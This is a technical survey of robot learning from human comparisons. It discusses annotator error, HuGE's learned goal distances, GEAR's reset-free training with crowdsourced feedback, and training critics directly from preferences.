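Filtering can fail when annotators consistently make the same error. Suppose 95 per cent of them prefer wrenching the door because they can't see the force. The reward model learns this preference and gives the correct minority answers a probability of 5 per cent. With the threshold above, the filter discards those answers, which are the only evidence of the mistake.

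*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tests errors that depend on what the clips show. Its simulated annotators make more mistakes when two clips are similar, when the motors' torques differ greatly, or when the reward model scores the clips similarly. Error rates ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. In most settings, methods with no filter did better than RIME, though on the Walker, errors tied to torque harmed RIME less than random ones did. Random reversals remain a common test of robustness, but good results on them are weak evidence that a method can handle consistent errors. *TREND* (2025), for example, reverses 20, 30 or 40 per cent of its scripted annotator's answers, regardless of what the clips show.

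### Weighing annotators

A program can also estimate the reliability of each annotator, rather than of each answer, by fitting a separate β for each person. Suppose that on some pair a reliable annotator picks the better clip 90 per cent of the time and a less reliable one 60 per cent. Their answers carry log odds of 2.20 and 0.41, so it takes six matching answers from people like the second to outweigh one from the first.

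This works if everyone wants the same thing. If Ann's taste is common and Ben's is rare, Ben's answers look like errors. A method that allows a negative β may even reverse them, counting each choice as evidence for the behaviour he rejected. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) instead treats differences between users as real and learns representative rewards from their preferences. Its tests used simulated users, with added faults that changed 16 or 28 per cent of their answers.

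Asking a person the same question twice helps to distinguish unusual preferences from careless mistakes. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which collects people's choices of suitable robot actions in everyday scenes, estimates the quality of its data this way. A person who slips at random in one comparison out of ten will give the same answer twice 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the time, however unusual their preferences. Repetition can't expose a misunderstanding, though, because a person who misreads every clip in the same way will still answer consistently.

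Screening annotators by their agreement with the designers can catch misunderstandings, but it also excludes people who understand the task and disagree. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI used a soft cutoff of 75 per cent agreement when it hired people to judge a language model's answers. OpenAI stated that it was training the model on its own researchers' preferences. For a robot meant to suit its users, the same cutoff could remove the opinions that the designers most need to hear.

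### Changing the question or training the annotator

Researchers can also try to make people's answers fit the model by selecting and training annotators. *RoboGaze* (2026) used seven annotators with degree-level technical backgrounds to find faults in computer-generated robot videos. Before starting, they completed a four-hour training session and practised on 30 clips. The three chosen as senior annotators had scored above 0.78 on kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

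Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested how far people's answers can be steered towards a chosen preference model without changing what they want. They tried three methods in grid games like the delivery game. Showing people each segment's total reward or regret brought their answers close to the matching model, but this is possible only when the reward is already known. Training people to judge by total reward or regret also worked well. Rewording the question helped for some models but not others.

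Training people on one task may not carry over to another, which matters because robots face many different tasks. In a follow-up experiment, people learned to follow a model in one game and then had to apply it in a new one. For one of the models, their answers in the new game fitted it no better than those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the combined training was too tiring.

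## 2019 to 2023: learning distance to a goal by asking which state is closer

Some researchers relied less on people's answers instead of trying to correct them. People judged which states were closer to the goal, and the robot learned from its own experience how to get there.

### Distance as travel time

A robot can learn one kind of distance without asking anybody. Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, define the distance from one state to another as the average number of time steps that the robot's current policy takes to get from the first to the second. Suppose a robotic hand touches a valve at step 20 of an attempt and has turned it halfway by step 50. That attempt gives a distance of 30 between the two states. A network learns to predict such gaps by minimising

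loss = average of ½ × (d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i))²

over pairs of states from the same attempt, where step j is no earlier than step i. This distance has a natural unit, the time step, and a natural zero point, since a state is no steps away from itself. Comparisons provide neither.

The learned distance ignores failures, because a pair of states counts only if the robot reached both in one attempt. If a two-step route sometimes leads to a dead end and a three-step route always works, the learned distance by the risky route is still 2, so a robot that always heads for the smallest distance will keep taking it. Hartikainen and colleagues instead use the negative distance as a reward, and the reinforcement learning algorithm minimises the total distance over the whole attempt. A robot stranded far from the goal adds a large distance to that total at every later step. They prove that this method leads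 to the shortest path if the same action always has the same result. Minimising the total also worked better than heading for the smallest distance in simulations with no element of chance, though they say they don't fully understand why.

Travel time measures how far apart two states are, but a person still has to indicate which state they want. In an experiment where a physical nine-jointed hand had to turn a valve by 180 degrees, a human operator looked at the final images of the ten latest attempts, along with the current goal, and typed the number of the image closest to the desired result. The state in that image became the new goal. The hand aimed for it and then moved at random for the last tenth of the attempt, which sometimes took it a little further.

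Ten such choices, all made in the first four hours of an eight-hour session, were enough for the hand to do about as well as it did with a hand-written reward. One choice among 11 images carries at most 3.5 bits, so the operator provided no more than 35 bits, and the rest of the information came from the robot's own experience.

In simulated running tasks, Hartikainen and colleagues tested their method, using 100 choices among five states each, against the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, using 750 comparisons. The newer method learned faster and better on every robot except the Hopper. However, the older method used a slower, on-policy algorithm, and the results for one robot were still incomplete when Hartikainen and colleagues submitted their paper.

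The learned distance is reliable only between states like those the robot has visited, so the person has to pick goals from them. Each pick covers a single state and doesn't help the robot judge the thousands of others it passes through, and the robot keeps exploring around the chosen state until the person picks again.

### Asking which of two states is closer

Torne and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), which trains a network on people's answers so that it can score states nobody has looked at. The annotator, who knows the goal, sees two states that the robot has reached and clicks on the one closer to the goal. The annotator can also click "I don't know", and if nobody answers within 30 seconds, training continues without an answer.

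The network learns d(s, g), with lower values for closer states, by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −Σ log [ exp(−d(c, g)) / (exp(−d(c, g)) + exp(−d(f, g))) ]

Here c is the state that the annotator called closer and f is the other one. (The equation printed in the paper lacks the minus signs before the distances, so it would give *higher* values to closer states, contrary to the paper's own text.)

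This distance measures how close people judge a state to be to the goal, rather than how long the robot would take to get there. An annotator can see that an arm holding the right block is closer to a finished tower, even if the robot has never built one and the time it would take is unknown.

### Choosing where to explore

The robot uses the learned distance in a loop:

1. The program picks a state b, called a breadcrumb, from all the states the robot has visited. States with a lower distance to the final goal g are more likely picks.
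2. The policy takes b as its goal and tries to return there. It stops on arrival, when time runs out, or when the robot is stuck.
3. The robot takes random actions from wherever it stopped, which may carry it somewhere new.
4. The program adds the attempt to its stored experience and trains the policy on that experience.
5. Every so often, annotators compare some of the states reached and the program updates d.

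The probability of picking b is

P(b) = exp(−α d(b, g)) / Σ exp(−α d(s, g))

where the sum runs over all visited states s. With three states at distances 1, 2 and 4, the formula gives these probabilities:

| | Nearest state | Middle state | Farthest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances 1, 2 and 4, α = 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Every distance doubled, α = 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

The arbitrary offset in the distances to each goal cancels here, but the scale still matters, so doubling every distance has the same effect as doubling α, which controls how strongly the learned distance influences the robot's choice of state. With α at zero, the robot picks all visited states equally often.

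A good value for α also depends on how many states the robot is choosing from. Suppose it has visited one state at distance 1 and a thousand at distance 4. With α = 1, it picks the closer state only 2 per cent of the time, because the other thousand together have most of the probability. With α = 3, it picks the closer state 89 per cent of the time. Raising α makes exploration more efficient if the distances are right, but also increases the damage if they are wrong.

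Step 3 is essential. When Torne and colleagues left out the random actions, the method failed. The policy became more and more consistent at reaching places it could already reach, but it stopped finding new ones.

### A policy that never sees the answers

The policy learns by copying the robot's own past actions. Suppose the program sends the robot towards an open microwave, and the arm bumps into the sliding cabinet and opens that instead. The attempt failed at its original goal, but it is a perfectly good example of how to open the cabinet. Hindsight relabelling stores it as one. For a state s_t, the action a_t taken there, and any state s_{t+h} that the robot reached later in the attempt, the program creates a training example:

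in state s_t, with goal s_{t+h}, take action a_t

The policy then learns to give these actions a high probability by minimising −Σ log π(a_t | s_t, s_{t+h}). Each pair of an earlier and a later state is one example, so a 100-step attempt, the length used in the simulated kitchen, gives 5,050 examples.

Reusing an attempt this way is valid because, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) points out, the same action in the same state has the same consequences whatever goal the robot is pursuing. The human answers affect only which attempts the robot makes, and do not appear in the policy's loss.

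If the arm spends 40 steps pressing against a wall, a policy that copies every step may learn to stay there. The program therefore deletes steps that change nothing. Without this deletion, the robot still reached its goal but learned much more slowly.

Hindsight relabelling existed long before HuGE, but it has an exploration problem. A policy trained only on goals it has reached must extrapolate to reach others. Torne and colleagues trained an agent this way in a simulated building with nine rooms, where the goal was a room on the far side of a wall. The agent had learned to reach places in the lower rooms, and when told to go to the upper one, it walked into the wall. An agent that explored wherever it had been least often did reach the room, but it searched rooms on both sides of the building first, whereas human answers guided exploration down the right side.

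### Comparisons from the order of time

When a person steers the arm through a task, the later of any two states is normally closer to completion, so the demonstration provides comparisons without anyone having to label them. A demonstration of n steps gives n(n + 1)/2 pairs of states, so 100 steps give 5,050 comparisons. The same demonstration can train both the distance function and the policy, which copies its actions.

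These comparisons are reliable only if the demonstrator makes steady progress. If the demonstrator drops a block and picks it up again, some comparisons will be wrong, because the block was closer to its destination before it fell. Comparisons based on time order also rarely contradict each other, so the gaps between learned distances can keep growing, which has the same effect on exploration as raising α.

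Five demonstrations made learning faster in the simulated tasks. In a block-stacking task, copying the demonstrations alone left the robot at an average distance of 1.91 from the goal, and further training with HuGE reduced this to 0.01. In Bandu, a game of building a structure from oddly shaped pieces, the distance fell from 4.21 to 1.87, but a robot that started without demonstrations eventually got closer, reaching 0.36.

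### Six simulated tasks

The main experiments used simulated annotators, which compared states using a hand-written reward for each task. In two tasks, an agent navigated either four rooms or a longer maze. In the other four, a robot arm pushed a puck around two walls, opened two cabinets and a microwave in sequence, stacked three blocks in order, or assembled a four-piece Bandu structure.

The table gives the average final distance to the goal over four runs. "Learned reward" is a version of the 2017 method. "Written reward" maximises the hand-written reward that the simulated annotators used. "Relabelling only" trains the policy as HuGE does, but does not return to chosen states to explore.

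| Task | HuGE | Learned reward | Written reward | Relabelling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| Pushing a puck | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 | 11.72 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Bandu | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 | 12.87 |

Each row has its own unit, so the numbers can be compared only within a row. HuGE did best in every task except the maze, where maximising the written reward brought the agent all the way to the goal.

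The most informative comparison is between HuGE and relabelling alone. Both train the policy the same way, with the same network, so the large difference between them must come from returning to promising states and exploring there. In a separate test in the four rooms, an agent that returned to its least-visited states, instead of those closest to the goal, finished at an average distance of 0.13 from it, against 0.02 with HuGE.

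The comparison with the learned reward is much less controlled. That baseline trained its policy with the on-policy algorithm PPO. Its reward model did not take the goal as an input, and its policy network was much smaller, with layers of 256 and 64 units where HuGE had four layers of 300 to 600. Any of these differences could have hurt the baseline's performance.

The written-reward results help separate the causes, because they also come from PPO but with the larger network and a reward free of annotator errors. In stacking and Bandu, PPO failed just as badly with this reward as with the learned one, so mistakes in learning the reward can't explain the baseline's failure there. In the maze, PPO succeeded with the written reward and failed with the learned one. This suggests that the learned reward was at fault, though the smaller network may have contributed.

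HuGE's advantage also varied between versions of the experiments. In the kitchen, the learned reward's average of 3.43 has a standard deviation of 4.37 over the four runs, so some runs must have gone far better than others. An earlier version of the work by Torne and colleagues, from May 2023, reports kitchen distances of 4.5 for HuGE and 5.5 for the learned reward. Those numbers appear to be on a different scale, but the two methods were much closer.

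### Volunteers in a simulated kitchen

To test with real people, the researchers built a website where volunteers could compare pictures of the simulated kitchen on a phone or computer. The instructions listed the three things to open and included a video of a successful attempt. In 12 hours, 109 people gave 2,678 answers, an average of about 25 each. A recommended set of 30 comparisons took less than two minutes, or under four seconds per answer.

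The robot learned the task from the crowd's answers, and learned it better than from the simulated annotator's. Torne and colleagues suggest that people's judgements contained information missing from the simple written reward. The crowd's answers also produced better results than 1,670 answers from four annotators. The researchers take this as a sign that variety among annotators does no harm, but the crowd gave 60 per cent more answers, which may fully explain the difference. In all three cases, the robot started from five demonstrations, so the volunteers were improving a policy already trained on examples of the task.

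These people were non-experts who needed no training in robotics, but they were not a cross-section of the public. They were unpaid acquaintances of the researchers' collaborators. Nearly half were between 18 and 24, and 72 per cent lived in the United States or Spain. About 39 per cent reported having a graduate or professional degree, and 34 per cent a college degree. Friends doing a two-minute favour may well be more careful than strangers who earn money by answering quickly. The study shows that people can answer these questions without expertise, but it is a weaker test of how well the method copes with careless answers.

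In smaller studies, the robot started without demonstrations. It learned the four-rooms task from 660 answers by two annotators and the puck task from 2,780 answers by four annotators. The learned-reward baseline failed on the four-rooms task with the same number of human answers.

### Two tasks on a physical robot

Torne and colleagues also trained a LoCoBot, a low-cost robot with one arm, to pick up socks and put them in the right places and, in a separate task, to draw the letter U on a magnetic drawing board. The robot's input was camera images of 64 by 64 pixels.

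| | Socks | Drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | about 130 | 150 |
| Training time | 20 to 30 hours | about 6 hours |
| Demonstrations at the start | 5 | 5 |

The paper's main text gives 20 hours for the socks, and an appendix gives about 30. The 109 volunteers worked only on the simulated kitchen, although MIT News' *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* credits them with these physical tasks. A single annotator answered the questions for each physical task.

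The annotator needed to give so few answers partly because the demonstrations supplied many more comparisons. A drawing attempt lasted 12 steps. If each of the five demonstrations was that long, the time order of their states provided 390 comparisons, more than twice as many as the annotator gave.

The robot has to know when it has reached a breadcrumb so that it can begin exploring. In simulation, the program could measure the distance between two sets of coordinates. For camera images, the researchers again relied on time. They trained a second network to recognise whether two images showed nearby states, using frames recorded close together in an attempt as examples of "near" and frames recorded far apart as examples of "far".

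Random exploration was poorly suited to drawing, because a stray movement leaves a mark on the board that the robot can't remove during that attempt. Almost any random action therefore spoils the attempt as an example of how to draw a U. The researchers had to limit exploration to a few steps at a time and extend the drawing gradually. They also had no reward to measure success by, so two people scored the finished letters out of ten.

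### How many answers, and how often

Learning a distance should require fewer human answers than having people choose states directly, because the network can apply each answer to states that nobody has judged. Torne and colleagues tested this in the four rooms with a simulated annotator. They compared HuGE with a version in which the annotator directly picked the next state to explore from, as in dynamical distance learning.

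| Attempts between rounds of questions | Answers saved by learning a distance | Failed runs with direct picks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 40% | none reported |
| 100 | 40% | 2 of 4 |
| 500 | 59% | 3 of 4 |

The savings in the last two rows depend on very few runs. With 500 attempts between rounds, only one run with direct picks succeeded. The failures are better evidence than the percentages. A robot with a single chosen state had nowhere better to go while it waited for the next round, but a robot with a learned distance function could keep moving outwards. HuGE reached the goal even when the researchers stopped updating the distance function early, though it took longer the earlier they stopped.

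Asking more often reduces the robot experience needed but requires more human answers. It makes sense to ask rarely in simulation, where experience is quick to collect, but it may be better to ask often on a physical robot, where each attempt takes time. Small batches were enough in either case. Five questions per round worked about as well as 20 or 100, while a single question per round worked much worse.

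### Do wrong answers only slow the robot down?

The main argument for HuGE is that annotators' mistakes make exploration less efficient but don't harm the policy. MIT News wrote that the robot "will eventually learn to complete the task even if users provide incorrect answers". Torne and colleagues tested this in the four rooms by adding random errors to their simulated annotator's distances. They varied the typical error from 0 to 1, where the whole journey from start to goal was about 1.6. The robot took longer as the errors grew, but still reached the goal every time.

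That was a severe test of robustness to random mistakes, but it didn't test mistakes that annotators share. If each distance has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, an annotator comparing two states whose distances to the goal differ by 0.5, roughly the gap between neighbouring rooms, gets 36 per cent of the answers wrong.

The May 2023 version of the work includes a test in which deliberately misleading answers steered the robot towards the room before the final one. The robot still learned to reach the goal, but the route to the goal passes through that room. The misleading answers therefore led it most of the way, and it only had to find the last door through random actions. A dead end on the opposite side of the building would have been a harder test.

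The sampling formula gives every visited state some chance of being chosen, but that chance may be far too small to help. For example, if the robot can explore only two places and mistaken answers put the useful one 10 units farther from the goal than the useless one, then with α = 1 the robot picks the useful place about once in 22,000 attempts. At one attempt per minute, that is about one visit every 15 days. Annotators who all make the same mistake could easily create a gap this large. Setting α to zero would avoid the problem, but the robot would then explore without guidance, which does not work in the tasks that need guidance most.

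Wrong answers can still do the policy some harm. They never enter its loss, but they affect which data it is trained on, and a policy that copies past actions is sensitive to how often each one appears in that data. Suppose two corridors lead from a junction to the goal, one short and one long. If wrong answers lead the robot down the long corridor in 90 of 100 attempts, 90 per cent of its examples of reaching the goal from the junction will use that corridor, and the policy will usually take it too. The robot still reaches the goal, which is all the method is meant to achieve. According to *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019), which introduced this way of training a policy, relabelling follows naturally from maximising the *probability* of reaching a goal, but not from minimising the time it takes.

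When outcomes depend on chance, the bias can also lower the success rate. Suppose yanking the microwave's handle opens the door a quarter of the time and a careful grasp always does. After 80 yanks and 20 careful grasps, a robot has 20 successes of each kind. Relabelling stores the 60 failed yanks as examples of reaching some other state, so they don't count against yanking when the goal is an open door. The policy learns to yank half the time and opens the door in 62.5 per cent of attempts, although it would succeed every time if it always grasped carefully.

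Repetition reduces this error. If the robot makes another 100 attempts with the new policy and learns only from those, it will have about 12.5 successful yanks and 50 successful grasps, so it will grasp 80 per cent of the time. But the robot has to keep attempting the same goal, and the human answers influence which goals it attempts.

Other work on relabelling has found related problems. *Goal-Conditioned Q-Learning as Knowledge Distillation* (2022) describes a similar bias that arises only when the same action can have different results. *C-Learning* (2020) concludes that relabelling combined with Q-learning gives "at best, a mediocre solution" in environments with chance and continuous states. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring instead of copying actions. Copying may be worse still, since Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling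 from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, found that Q-learning outperformed it on relabelled data. Copying helped only when they restricted it to actions that brought the robot closer to the goal, according to the Q-learning estimates. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) adds negative feedback to this kind of training, which otherwise learns only from what an action achieved.

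A policy trained this way therefore has faults, and bad answers can make some of them worse. The separation still helps protect against one serious failure. A robot that maximises a learned reward can settle permanently on a behaviour that the reward overrates, such as moving a spoon behind a patient's head. With HuGE, the robot would explore too much around the same overrated state, and the policy would become very good at reaching it. But the operator would still give the policy the true goal when using it, and any attempt that had passed through that goal would be a valid example of how to get there.

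Later studies have mostly tested whether human feedback helps exploration, not whether the policy is unaffected by errors in that feedback. In *GUIDE* (2024), people gave feedback in real time, and the agents they guided explored faster in the first ten minutes than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which later caught up and explored at a similar rate. *CueLearner* (2025) uses relative feedback from people to start a robot's exploration. It describes using human annotators for all the experiments as impractical, so most of them used programs instead, and real human feedback was used to train one navigation policy for a physical robot.

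### Tasks without a final state

This approach requires describing the task as a state to reach, and walking has no such state. Hartikainen and colleagues got around this in their simulated running tasks by having the annotator always choose the state farthest forward, so that the goal moved ahead of the robot. This works for running as far as possible, but there is no equally simple method for walking smoothly or at a steady pace.

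A goal state can also specify details that don't matter to the task. A photograph of socks in the right corners, for example, also shows where the arm happened to be. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* explains that hindsight experience replay, the best-known form of relabelling, avoids this by assuming that designers can supply a rule for which goal each state achieves. The rule might consider only the position of the socks. Writing it takes some of the task-specific engineering that human answers were supposed to replace, and earlier systems typically reduced the goal to a few numbers, such as an object's location. The valve-turning hand had to match a whole image of 3,072 numbers. In a simulated version of that task, hindsight experience replay learned from coordinates but failed with images.

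The physical experiments also required a reset after each attempt. The researchers built a mechanism to put the socks back in their original corners and wrote a script to wipe the drawing board. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* describes their next system, which aimed to train without such resets.

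## Late 2023: physical robots that train without resets, guided by paid online annotators

HuGE's physical robots needed the scene reset after every attempt. Resetting takes no effort in simulation, but with a physical robot somebody has to restore the scene by hand or build a mechanism to do it.

Training often fails if the robot carries on from wherever it stopped. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this on 16 simulated tasks in which an arm puts an object on a dish or similar target. They started from OpenVLA, a large policy already trained on human demonstrations, and varied how often they reset the scene. OpenVLA reached 65 per cent success with a reset after every task, 37 per cent with one after every four tasks, and 0 per cent with one after every 32. Between resets, the objects drifted apart until the arm could no longer reach them.

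Earlier researchers had trained a second policy to undo the first one's work, or chosen tasks that reset each other. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) reports that one group used tasks that reset each other to train a robotic hand for more than 60 hours without human resets. But the robot then also needs a reward for returning to a starting state, and that reward has to make sense in every unusual situation the robot reaches.

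Human comparisons can replace the written reward, but HuGE also relies on resets. When every attempt begins at the same place, the robot has reached each stored state from that place at least once, so some route exists. Without resets, the robot may have reached a promising state from the other side of the room and be unable to get there from where it is now.

### Choosing a sub-goal within reach

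Balsells, Torne and colleagues dealt with this in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, published in late 2023. Their system, Guided Exploration for Autonomous Reinforcement learning (GEAR), trains a single goal-conditioned policy to travel in both directions:

1. The program sets a goal g, which is either the target of the task or the robot's starting position. Each time the robot reaches one, the program switches to the other.
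2. Every few steps, the program draws a batch of candidate sub-goals from the states the robot has visited.
3. A density model estimates how common each pair of current state and candidate is in the stored data. The program drops any candidate whose pair falls below a threshold.
4. The program picks one of the remaining candidates at random, favouring those with a low learned distance to g, and the policy heads for it.
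5. If no candidate remains, the robot takes random actions.

The policy learns from all this experience by hindsight relabelling, as in HuGE, which means it copies past journeys. The method therefore uses density to judge reachability, because many recorded journeys from one state to another give the policy many examples to copy.

Suppose a wheeled robot has wandered into a corner behind a sofa, and its goal is at the far end of the room. It has often been beside the goal, but never on a journey that passed through this corner. If the threshold is five past journeys and the program samples by exp(−distance), the filter changes the choice completely:

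| Candidate | Learned distance to goal | Past journeys from this corner | Chance without filter | Chance with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the goal | 1 | 0 | 87% | 0% |
| End of the sofa | 3 | 12 | 12% | 88% |
| Along the back wall | 5 | 30 | 2% | 12% |

Without the filter, the robot would usually be sent to the spot beside the goal and would drive into the sofa. More human feedback wouldn't correct this, because the annotators are right that the spot is closest to the goal. The distance d(s, g) doesn't depend on where the robot is. Once the robot has rounded the end of the sofa, the spot beside the goal may well pass the filter.

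The threshold needs tuning. Balsells and colleagues tried thresholds of 1, 5, 10 and 20 in a simulated building with four rooms, and 5 worked best. Choosing a new sub-goal every 5 or 10 steps worked about equally well. Choosing one at every step left the robot too little time to make progress, and waiting 20 steps made it wander aimlessly.

### Four simulated tasks

The simulated tests covered the four rooms, a wheeled robot in a furnished home, an arm pushing a puck, and an arm opening and closing a microwave. A simulated annotator answered the questions. Training ran without resets, but the researchers tested saved copies of each policy from the normal starting position.

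They compared GEAR with five other methods:

- HuGE, which chooses sub-goals without checking whether the robot can reach them.
- Relabelling only, which alternates between the two end points and uses no sub-goals.
- The 2017 method of learning a reward from comparisons, applied in both directions.
- A hand-written reward for going to the goal and back.
- A reward from a classifier, a network trained to tell goal states from the states the policy visits.

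GEAR learned all four tasks, and more efficiently than any of the other methods, averaged over four runs. The comparisons with HuGE and with relabelling only are the most informative, because those methods train their policies the same way GEAR does. The comparison with the hand-written reward is less informative, because that baseline trained its policy with PPO, as it did in the HuGE experiments.

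In the puck task, the researchers also counted how often the robot reached the sub-goals it was given. GEAR's robot reached a much higher share than HuGE's, even though HuGE set only one sub-goal per attempt and so allowed more time to reach it. GEAR also solved the task more efficiently, so the difference suggests that HuGE was wasting attempts on places the robot couldn't reach. The share of sub-goals reached would be weak evidence on its own, because a program that proposed only familiar places would score very well and learn nothing new.

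### A living room and a bowl

Balsells and colleagues then trained two physical robots with answers from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, learned to travel between opposite corners of a furnished room. A Franka arm learned to push a bowl between two corners of a small arena.

| | TurtleBot | Franka arm |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 453 | 200 |
| Annotators | 40 | 22 |
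| Time | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| Teleoperated trajectories at the start | about 10 | 10 |

The annotators could work from anywhere, through a website like HuGE's, and the robot did not wait for their answers. It kept practising with the latest distance function, which the program updated when new answers came in. For the TurtleBot, the annotators gave about one answer a minute.

Both robots learned their tasks, though in the Franka run a person nudged the bowl about once every 30 minutes, when it got stuck in a corner.

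### Who gave the answers

Workers earned $0.50 for each set of 12 questions, which took about two minutes. Four of the 12 were about a control task with known answers, and the researchers rejected anyone who did worse on these than one wrong answer and one "I don't know". Someone who clicked one of the two states at random would still pass 5 times in 16. The researchers also required Amazon's "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gives to workers with a record of accepted work.

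In a separate experiment in the four simulated rooms, they compared answers from different kinds of people:

| Annotators | Number of people | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 66 | 445 |
| Volunteers from a university mailing list, mostly experts in computing or robotics | 29 | 752 |
| An acquaintance with no knowledge of either field | 1 | 327 |
| An expert who knew the project well | 1 | 341 |

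Screening reduced the 78 workers to 66. GEAR learned the task from each of these sources and from the simulated annotator, and it performed no worse with the non-experts' answers.

This is good, if unsurprising, evidence that people can say without training which of two positions on a floor plan is closer to a third. The four-rooms task is the simplest of the set, and the experiment doesn't show whether a crowd could judge, say, which of two half-assembled objects is nearer completion. Questions that a crowd can answer are very cheap to ask. If each accepted worker did one set, the 445 answers cost about $33, or seven cents each, before Amazon's fees.

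### What the robots still depended on

Balsells and colleagues list as a limitation that each answer provides only one bit of information. For the TurtleBot, the answers total at most 57 bytes over eight hours, so nearly everything the policy learned about moving around the room must have come from the robot's practice and the teleoperated trajectories.

Those trajectories take a lot of effort to collect, and GEAR uses them to get the robot started. Without any data, a robot initially has no familiar pairs of states, so every candidate fails the filter and the robot can only move at random. Even poor data help. In one simulated test, starting with more data from random driving improved the results because it enlarged the set of places that counted as reachable.

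Density is also a rough substitute for reachability. The researchers accept it only for a small class of "quasistatic" systems, in which, roughly speaking, things stay put when the robot stops moving. Even there, density measures how often the robot has made a journey, not how reliably it can make it. Five successes in five tries count the same as five in a thousand. Because the model scores the start and destination together, every journey from a rarely visited position looks rare. A robot in such a position may therefore reject every sub-goal, including easy ones, and fall back on random movement when guidance would help most.

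Both rooms needed preparation, although the paper's abstract describes robots that can "simply be placed in real-world environments". A camera above the TurtleBot tracked a red and a blue hemisphere on its body to get its heading and two position coordinates, and the camera's depth sensor prevented collisions. The policy used those three numbers to choose whether to turn left, turn right, go forward or stay still. For the Franka, a colour filter located the bowl. Balsells and colleagues say that such tracking takes considerable tuning, and they leave learning from images to future work. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), makes the general point that a robot can need fewer manual resets and still depend on a prepared workspace, a backup controller or expert corrections.

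The system doesn't guarantee safety either, and random exploration is risky near a staircase or a glass table. It also requires a task that the robot can undo. A robot can move a bowl back and forth repeatedly, but the drawing robot from the HuGE experiments could not have erased its letters.

### Reset-free training in 2026

Researchers are still working on reset-free training, but the recent systems closest to GEAR have replaced human comparisons with other methods. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FIND, which uses a vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text. After each attempt, the model identifies which of eight listed tasks are possible from the current state of the table. The tasks form four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. Among the possible tasks, the program favours those with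 the lowest recent success rate. The model then judges whether an attempt succeeded by comparing images from before and after it. The feasibility check serves much the same purpose as GEAR's density filter.

In a typical six-hour run, FIND's robot made 456 attempts, and people had to rearrange the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes. The Franka needed help less often, but FIND's table held cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a stand to hang it on. Most interventions came after a dropped object landed awkwardly. Over five runs, the average success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55 to 71.9 per cent.

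Occasional resets may be a better goal than none. When Wu and colleagues added a reset whenever an object fell off the table or out of reach, the success rate of SpatialVLA, another pre-trained policy, rose from 14 to 64 per cent. This method also did best when every method had the same total number of resets. Training the policy to reset the scene itself did no better than resetting on a fixed schedule, because resetting was as hard to learn as the original tasks. Their program detected lost objects using information available only in a simulator, though a person glancing at a camera feed could presumably do the same.

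People still supervise robots remotely, but mostly by taking over the controls. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two operators look after twelve robots. One steers a robot remotely when it gets into trouble, and the other walks the floor, resetting scenes and calling for takeovers. *Learning While Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots, using the robots' own attempts, human interventions and a reward for success. The policy reached 95 per cent average success on eight tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) also uses human interventions in the initial training of its fleet. Crowdsourcing continues too, but *CrowdMAPS* (2026) asked its 47 recruits, most with little or no experience of robotics, to supply actions for the robot to imitate.

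Researchers still collect human comparisons of physical robots' behaviour. In 2026, Torne and colleagues collected 295 pairs for the single task of putting toast on a plate, but they used the answers to train a reward model rather than to tell the robot where to explore next.

The most likely reason for the change is that robots now start with more skill. FIND assumes a policy that can already do each task some of the time, and it began with 50 demonstrations of each. Such a robot needs practice more than guidance. When it gets stuck, an operator can take over and show it how to recover, whereas a comparison only indicates which of two states is closer to the goal. GEAR's use of comparisons makes most sense when the robot can't yet do the task and its supervisors can't do it by remote control either.

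## 2023 to 2026: training the policy directly from comparisons and corrections

In the standard method, comparisons train a reward model, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on its scores. That algorithm usually needs a critic, a network that estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the robot will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, count up to four networks: the reward model, one or two critics and the policy. An error in the reward model passes into the critic and from there into the policy. Each network also has its own settings to tune. For example, to decide when to stop training the reward model, an engineer needs extra comparisons to check it, and these take the most effort to collect.

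Hejna and Sadigh noticed that the critic already contains the reward. By definition,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′)

where V(s′) is the average value of the state that follows and γ is the discount factor. So r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′), and they put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the reward. The comparisons then train the critic, with no reward network in between.

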